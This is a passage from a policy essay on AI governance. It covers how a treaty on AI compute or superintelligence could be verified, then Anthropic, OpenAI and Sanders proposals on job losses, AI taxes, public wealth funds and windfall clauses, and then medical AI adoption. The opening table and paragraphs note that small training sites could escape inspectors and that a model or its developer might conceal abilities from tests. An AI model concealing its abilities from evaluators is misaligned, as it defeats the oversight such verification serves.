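| Large data centres | Satellite images, power supply, cooling equipment | What the chips are computing |
| Advanced chips | Factory output, sales records, location checks | Smuggled chips and old stock |
| Training and safety practices | Evaluators inside the company | Records the company withholds |
| More efficient training methods | No dependable check from outside | Nearly all of it |
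| Whether a model is superintelligent | Tests of its abilities | Abilities that the model or its developer conceals |

Inspectors could enforce a limit on the very largest training runs much more reliably than the bill's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because a site small enough to hide could reach that threshold. Suppose each chip carries out 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second and needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. A site with 1,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 116 days and draw only 1.5 megawatts, little enough to hide among ordinary buildings. A site with 100,000 chips would reach it in about 28 hours but draw 150 megawatts, which is hard to conceal.

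Counting chips would also not show how their owner uses them. The same data centre can be used to serve customers and to train a new model on the same day. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records from the machines, or people on site whom the owner could not mislead. Anthropic's evaluators are the closest example so far, and even a company that invited them in has reportedly limited their access. A government guarding military secrets would probably allow much less.

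Limits on chips or training compute at least give inspectors something to measure. A treaty banning AGI or superintelligence would require them to judge a system's abilities, and a government accused of breaking it could reply that its system did not meet the definition. The inspectors would then need an agreed test, a comparison group and the right to examine the model, because the size of the data centre alone would not show whether the system met the definition.

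## Proposals to spread the benefits and support displaced workers

Slowing AI down would give workers and governments more time to adapt, but it would not determine who receives the income AI produces. Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals on this in 2026, and politicians as different as Sanders and Trump want the public to own part of the AI companies. The main proposals depend on economic statistics, a company's size or a vote in Congress, so none of them requires anyone to decide whether AGI has arrived.

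### Anthropic's three tiers

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework for US policy on job losses. Its main trigger is the unemployment rate, which the government already measures every month and most people understand.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all Americans; wage insurance; tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff; training grants |
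| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; aid for the worst-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; new taxes; possibly a basic income or a public fund that owns shares in AI companies |

Anthropic wants governments to begin the Tier 1 measures now because they make sense in almost any scenario. The 5% figure is therefore more a description of that tier than a trigger for action. Tier 3 has no figure, and its threshold would depend greatly on which past peak in US unemployment is used, since the rate reached nearly 15% in April 2020 and about 25% in 1933.

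Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. For example, someone who goes from $60,000 a year to $40,000 might receive half the difference, $10,000 a year, for two years. Anthropic cites US evidence that such schemes get more people back to work and pay for themselves through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The evidence for longer unemployment benefits is stronger. During the 2008 recession and the pandemic, they did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep buying essentials. Under the current system, extensions often start late and unevenly across states, so Anthropic wants them to be triggered automatically.

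At Tier 2, Anthropic would also support rules on how fast firms replace workers. The rules would have to bind every firm, because a firm that slowed down on its own would lose customers to its rivals.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay accompanying the framework, Amodei argues for accepting the inefficiency that such measures cause, since growth from AI would probably make up for it. His company is more cautious, warning that tax credits for keeping staff can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. It also warns that some early measures could do harm if demand for human labour fell permanently, because they tie income more closely to employment.

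The government would pay for most of Tiers 1 and 2. New taxes on AI companies appear only in Tier 3, where Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". The company's firmest proposals are therefore mostly those that would cost it least. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $200 million to a fund for research, including trials of promising policies.

### Jobs in late 2026

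Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, below the lowest tier, but the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month while 178,000 people left the labour force.

This could make unemployment a poor trigger. According to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*, the labour force was about 170.5 million, of whom 6.9 million were unemployed. If another ten million people lost their jobs and all gave up looking, the unemployment rate would rise only to about 4.3%. Anthropic also wants governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income, but it does not say what level of any of these would start a tier. It proposes a government unit to flag early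 signs of disruption, but does not say who would certify that a tier had begun.

The unemployment rate also doesn't show why people are unemployed. High interest rates could push it to 10% even if AI played no part. The cause hardly matters for unemployment benefits, because people need an income however they lost their jobs, but it matters a lot for rules that slow the use of AI.

Some evidence suggests that AI has already affected employment. Anthropic cites studies finding weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the US occupations most exposed to AI. However, its economist Peter McCrory wrote in July that he saw no significant effect on the overall US labour market, according to Fortune (2026). These findings can both be right because entry-level workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. AI is also creating jobs for now. The Los Angeles Times credits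 investment in AI with raising blue-collar hiring, and factories and construction firms added 21,000 jobs in November.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income looks more worrying. Workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Gross domestic income is everything that workers, businesses and others earn from production in the country, about $33 trillion a year. Labour's share peaked at about 58% in 1970, and 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 with a share below half. At the 1970 share, workers would now receive about $2.8 trillion more a year.

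Most of the proposed causes of the fall in labour's share of income predate today's AI. Economists point to earlier automation, cheap imports, weaker unions and the growth of very large, productive companies. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg for *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026) that the productivity gains behind the recent fall largely predate the AI boom. He used another official measure, on which labour's share was 52.8% in the second quarter, also a record low.

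AI could be contributing to the fall in workers' share of income in two ways. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, says it can do some tasks that highly paid people used to do, so a computer science graduate might still find a job but at a lower salary. Workers' share can also fall without any displacement, because technology companies are making huge profits from the AI build-out and employ few people. If total income were $100 and workers got $52, an extra $4 of profit from selling chips would reduce their share from 52% to 50%, even if nobody lost a job or took a pay cut. The 49.6% figure does not show how much of the fall comes from either effect or from the older causes.

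Official statistics also understate labour income because they leave out the pay that many partners in law firms and hedge funds receive as a share of profits. The remaining income doesn't all go to investors. Townhall's *A New Study Pokes a Major Hole in the Left’s ‘Late-Stage Capitalism’* (2026), an article on a conservative site, cites the Tax Foundation's estimate that capital receives between 17% and 24% of income. Much of the other non-labour income covers taxes and the wearing out of buildings and equipment. This doesn't alter the downward trend in labour's share, but a tax on investors' income would have far less than half the economy to draw on.

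### Who would pay

OpenAI published its own proposals, which it calls "early and exploratory", in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*, they include safety nets that expand automatically when disruption passes preset thresholds. This design is similar to Anthropic's tiers. OpenAI also suggests trials of a four-day week without loss of pay. CFO Dive quotes its tax proposals, which include higher taxes on capital gains and company profits, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" and taxes on automated labour.

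| Proposal | Who pays | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Capital accounts | Government, perhaps with shares from AI companies | Nothing; they should start before job losses are visible |
| Public wealth fund | AI companies' shareholders, through a gift or a tax | A law or agreement; under Sanders's bill, AI revenue of $200 million a year |
| Basic income | Taxpayers, perhaps mainly investors and AI companies | A large and lasting fall in demand for labour |
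| Tax on AI use | AI companies and, through higher prices, their customers | Anthropic's Tier 3 |
| Higher taxes on capital and profits | Investors and companies | Tier 3 for Anthropic; no fixed trigger for OpenAI |
| Windfall clause | The company that made the promise | Profits above an agreed level |

**Capital accounts** are investments that the government makes in each person's name. An account opened today would do little for someone who loses a job in 2028, because the money takes decades to grow substantially. At 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,400 in five years and $15,000 in forty. Anthropic agrees, and says the accounts should therefore start early and displaced workers would also need income support.

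**Taxes on capital and profits** would address a weakness in the present system, which taxes work more heavily than investment. Suppose, for illustration, that a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 20%. If total income is $100 and labour's share falls from 60% to 40%, revenue falls from $26 to $24, just as more people need help. The economy would have to grow by about 8% to make up the difference. The standard objection is that taxing capital discourages investment and therefore growth. Amodei replies that powerful AI could make growth so robust that sharing it becomes the harder problem. He may be right, but a government that raised these taxes before such growth appeared would be relying on a forecast.

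Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) describes many of OpenAI's ideas as politically implausible for now, because Republicans have spent decades cutting taxes on capital. It also notes that Congress acted quickly in the crises of 2008 and 2020. But those emergency measures mostly spent borrowed money, and a permanent tax would be harder to pass.

**A tax on AI use** could apply to computing power, revenue or tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. It would be simple to collect, but it would fall equally on a hospital that used AI to catch prescribing errors and a call centre that used it to replace staff. A tax on compute or tokens would also weaken as models became more efficient, just as compute thresholds become outdated. Anthropic acknowledges that broad taxes may lack precision, but says that taxes linked to displacement would be harder to administer. Progress'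 *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* argues for a British AI dividend fund and proposes taxing exceptional monopoly profits. This tax would avoid the problem by exempting productive investment.

**A basic income** is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Its main problem is cost. Paying $1,000 a month to each of 340 million Americans would take about $4.1 trillion a year, or 12% of national income. Amodei again points to growth as the answer. The same payment would take 6% of an economy twice as large. He accepts that money would not give people purpose, which he considers the more important problem and one that policy can't solve directly.

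### Public ownership of AI companies

OpenAI's paper also proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI doesn't specify where the fund would get its money. Gardels recalls in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that Altman has separately suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund kept them all, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years.

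A smaller proposal emerged in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported very early talks about OpenAI and other AI companies each giving the US government a 5% stake. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the other companies had indicated that it would take part. Trump prefers voluntary stakes, whereas Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares.

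The Sanders bill has a clear trigger of at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, but it may reach too far. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that a huge number of companies could count as AI companies. Covered companies would have to split off any other businesses and give the government half of any new equity they issued, including shares for employees.

The main objection to public ownership is that it gives the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI, for example, would lose money if it blocked a dangerous model. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. Some see an advantage in ownership because it would give the public influence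 over companies' decisions. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an independent commission that would use its votes to stop companies from making harmful decisions.

Independent managers and non-voting shares would reduce the conflict of interest, but the public would give up the control that Sanders wants. Some conflict would also remain, since even non-voting shares lose value when a regulator delays a product. The value of a fund that held shares across the whole economy would depend much less on any single decision.

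Diversification also partly answers Futurism's complaint that a fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Sanders's office replies that if AI companies lost value, they, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would indeed lose no money spent on shares, because it would pay nothing for them. But if the fund's value halved, so would a dividend set at 5% of it.

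### What a 5% stake would pay

A fund that owned 5% of AI companies worth $10 trillion in total would hold $500 billion in shares. If it paid out 4% a year, it would distribute $20 billion, or about $59 for each of 340 million people. Average pay in November was $38.10 an hour, so each person's annual dividend would equal about an hour and a half of work.

Sanders's office estimates that its fund would pay more than $1,000 a person. This is over 17 times as much because the fund would hold ten times the stake, in companies worth about $14 trillion, and pay out 5% a year.

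Replacing wages would be much harder. Workers' pay and benefits come to about $16.4 trillion a year, roughly 820 times what the 5% fund would distribute. To cover that amount, even a fund with a 50% stake and a 4% payout would need the companies to be worth about $820 trillion. Even all the income capital receives today, between $5.6 trillion and $7.9 trillion on the Tax Foundation's figures, would not be enough.

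Such a fund could therefore replace wages only if AI companies earned about as much as all workers do now and the public owned most of them. People could live on a smaller dividend if AI made food, housing and medical care much cheaper. But before such changes, a dividend would be a small supplement to people's pay.

Paying fewer people is the quickest way to raise each payment. If the $20 billion went only to the 6.9 million people unemployed in November, each would get about $2,900 a year. That is only about 4% of average annual pay, and the payment would fall to less than $1,200 at 10% unemployment. Targeting the unemployed would also turn the fund into a form of unemployment insurance, so people who kept their jobs would no longer share in the gains.

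Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, make a similar criticism of Altman's plan. They value 5% of six large companies at about $800 billion. Selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade if share prices rose 10% a year, but then the fund would be empty. They want a permanent fund like Norway's, which holds about $2.2 trillion and contributes more to the national budget than oil does. The comparison supports a permanent fund, but Norway has less than 2% of America's population, so a fund of the same size would provide far less per person in America.

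Other countries will find it harder to share in the benefits, because most of the leading AI companies are American and a US fund would pay Americans. In November Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, ordered a study of an AI wealth fund inspired by Sanders's idea, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. His government hasn't said how it would finance the fund. It already requires foreign AI investors to contribute to infrastructure and training, which may be a more realistic way for a country without large AI companies to benefit from foreign ones.

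### Promising a windfall in advance

A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). For example, a company might promise 20% of any annual profit above $500 billion. If it made a profit of $600 billion, it would owe $20 billion, the same amount the 5% fund would distribute.

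A company would be much more willing to make this promise while such profits seem unlikely than once it is earning $600 billion, which is a reason to ask early. The promise costs little at that stage, so it is easy to dismiss as publicity. A more serious objection is that the company could avoid paying by moving profits to an affiliate or changing its rules. To prevent this, the promise would have to be a contract that covered the whole corporate group and that an outside beneficiary could enforce in court.

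Anthropic made a looser commitment in October 2026. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company said it would place 5% of its shares in a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. It may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Possible uses include donations to charities and direct payments to groups such as workers displaced by AI.

This differs from a windfall clause because the board has discretion over additions, Anthropic owns the fund, and the trigger is the company's value, so the fund could grow before Anthropic made large profits. It is also unclear whether each 50% rise builds on the last or is half of the baseline. If the company's value reached ten times the baseline, the first reading would give five additions and a total stake of 15%, while the second would give 18 additions and a total stake of 41%.

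Anthropic has promised to publish the thresholds and the fund's governance later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The fund, the founders' pledge to donate 80% of their equity, and a matching scheme for employees' donations will together direct about 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes. Musk suggested giving the shares "directly to the public".

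### From a diagnostic result to better care

Some benefits of AI would reach people as better or cheaper services, without any dividend. Medicine is a good example. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft AI published in *Science* in October 2026, in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians each diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials.

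That is a large difference, but it was measured with simulated patients, who don't forget when the pain started or leave before the blood test comes back. A correct diagnosis also helps only if it changes the patient's care. Suppose a system correctly diagnosed 300 more out of 1,000 real patients than physicians did. If the better diagnosis changed treatment for 30% of them, or 90 people, and the new treatment worked for half, 45 people would benefit.

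Only a clinical trial can replace those made-up figures with real ones. Researchers could randomly assign some clinics to use the system and others to work as usual, then compare deaths, complications, unnecessary tests and how long patients waited for the right treatment. They would also need to test doctors using the system, since hospitals would probably introduce it that way. A doctor might reject its correct answers or accept its mistakes, and the study's scores don't show how often either would happen.

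A regulator would then have to decide whether to approve a particular version for a particular use, as with a certificate of AGI, and the developer might soon want to replace that version. Amodei worries that agencies built for a slower pace will delay medical advances that come from AI. Drugs typically take seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and he wants agencies to set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments. For example, a trial could recruit fewer patients for its comparison group. This could save years if the simulations are accurate, but regulators can establish that only by checking them against real patients.

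Approval would leave open who is liable for mistakes. A doctor might be sued for following a wrong suggestion or for overruling a correct one. If doctors bear all the risk, they have reason to order extra tests to protect themselves, which would use up some of the savings. If developers bear it, they may offer the system only for easy cases. A rule could divide responsibility, for example by making the developer liable for faults in the system and the hospital for using it outside its approved purpose.

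Adoption also depends on who pays for the system and how hospitals are funded. A hospital that charges for each test would lose income if AI reached the right diagnosis with fewer tests, while one with a fixed annual budget would save money. An insurer might refuse to cover the system until a trial showed that it improved health or reduced costs. The same model could therefore spread at different speeds in different countries, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's effects depend on how institutions adopt it. Governments can fund trials, clarify liability and change how they pay hospitals without waiting for agreement that AGI has arrived.
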